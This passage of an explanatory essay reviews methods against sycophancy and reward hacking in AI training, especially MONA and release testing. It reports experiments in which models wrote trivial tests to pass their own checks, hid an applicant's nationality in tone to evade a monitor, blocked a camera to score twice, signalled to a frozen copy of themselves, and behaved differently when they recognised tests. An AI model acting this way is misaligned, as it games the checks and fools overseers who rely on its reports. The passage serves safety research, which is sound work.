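The method trains the model to give its neutral answer even when the prompt contains a cue, without providing any information about whether that answer is correct. If it is wrong, the model learns to repeat the error consistently. The model may also learn to ignore relevant evidence. If the bookkeeper mentions that her bank statement shows a different total, the chatbot should change its answer. The experiment covered only questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't show that the training would stop a chatbot from praising a bad plan.

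### MONA and approval-directed agents

An AI agent that works in many steps can influence its later verdicts by what it does early on. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each step with all the reward that follows. Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes that credit:

- ordinary training: reward for this step + expected reward from all later steps
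- MONA: reward for this step + an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be

The overseer may be a person or another model, and gives the estimate without seeing what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In the main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote a program. An AI judge scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the task they covered. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. With some invented numbers, the choice at the first step looks like this:

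| First step | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivial tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests, while MONA gives the model no incentive either way. The results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, even though both models had received the same feedback.

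In a second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality. The differences in tone also appeared when the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, so evading the monitor may not have been their main cause.

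The third task was a small grid world in which an agent could block a camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that ordinary training led to this cheat 91.5% of the time, while MONA with an ideal overseer never did. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with a trained model. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the ideal overseer. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, versus about a million in the original, so the agent may have had too little training.

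MONA develops an idea proposed in 2014 by Paul Christiano, who also led the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games. An approval-directed agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after long thought, and has no separate goal. Christiano argued that such an agent avoids locking in its designers' mistakes, because the overseer can approve corrections to the agent itself. However, the agent acts only on plans that look good to both it and the overseer. In chess, it would pass over a brilliant move that the overseer couldn't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues accept the same limitation in MONA, which they don't recommend for today's systems.

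Although MONA relies more heavily on approval, it addresses one of approval's faults by preventing the agent from arranging for better verdicts later. It doesn't make the overseer's verdicts more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't fix flattery, which takes only one step.

They also disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used its result as the approval for the first step. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy, so the cheating returned. This is good evidence against judging an agent by outcomes it can manipulate. It is weaker evidence against judging a shopping chatbot by outcomes, since the chatbot's advice can't change whether a television has 8K resolution. Hindsight therefore seems better than foresight unless the agent can manipulate the outcomes.

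### The decision to release

If training goes wrong, a developer can still refuse to launch the model. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let such problems block it. Such a test needs about 2,200 prompts for each version to reliably detect a rise in sycophancy from 5% to 7%.

A test that can block a launch gives developers a reason to tune the model to pass it. If a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing each time and the developer keeps adjusting and retesting it, there is a 65% chance that it will pass at least one of ten attempts. Using new questions for each attempt stops the developer from tuning the model to particular questions, but a faulty model can still pass by chance. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, so dangerous capabilities could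 go unnoticed before launch. Flattery could go unnoticed in the same way.

When expert testers dislike a model that users prefer, they may have noticed a fault that users miss or enjoy, so averaging the two opinions makes little sense. A developer can reasonably hold the launch until someone has investigated the testers' concerns, even though testers can be wrong about what users need and a false alarm delays a good model.

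Long-term measures would come closest to what developers want to know. A company could give randomly chosen groups different versions of a model for several months, then check whether the accounts balanced or the plan worked. Continued use is a poor substitute, since people may return to a chatbot that flatters them. Cursor's count of the code that survives in a project and Liang and colleagues' regret rate are steps toward long-term measurement. The main obstacle is that the company may have replaced the model by the end of a six-month trial.

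### The methods compared

| Method | Does it add information about correctness? | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | | | |
| AI critic | Yes, if it spots errors the evaluator misses | Someone must check its claims | Invented faults, shared blind spots |
| Debate | Some for people, unreliable for AI judges | More reading for each verdict | Persuasive false arguments |
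| Simulated hindsight | Yes, if the simulation is accurate | Building the simulation | Distant or invisible consequences |
| **Reward** | | | |
| Tests and proofs | Yes, for whatever they cover | Writing good checks | Hard-coding, gaps in coverage |
| Rubrics | Yes, as much as their authors know | Experts' time | Missing criteria, box-ticking |
| Group of reward models | No, it slows the drift | Memory and computing time | Biases that all the models share |
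| **Update** | | | |
| KL limit, early stopping | No, they slow the drift | Lost improvement | The same faults, more slowly |
| Consistency training | No, it spreads answers the model already gives | Preparing paired prompts | Errors on neutral questions |
| MONA | No, it removes the reward for multi-step tricks | Good plans the overseer can't foresee | Flattery and other one-step faults |
| **Release** | | | |
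| Sycophancy tests | Yes, where the answers are known | Large, fresh test sets | Untested faults, models that recognise tests |
| Expert judgement | Yes, within the experts' knowledge | Delays and false alarms | Faults the experts miss |
| Long-term measures | Yes, but late | Months of waiting | Harm that nobody discovers |

Methods that only slow the drift are more useful when combined with sources of information that reveal errors late. Suppose the ratio of convincing errors to correct answers grows 12.5% each round, as in the bookkeeping example, and the errors take three months to discover. In that time, the ratio grows 4.6-fold with weekly rounds but 1.4-fold with monthly rounds of the same strength, which leaves the developer far less to undo.
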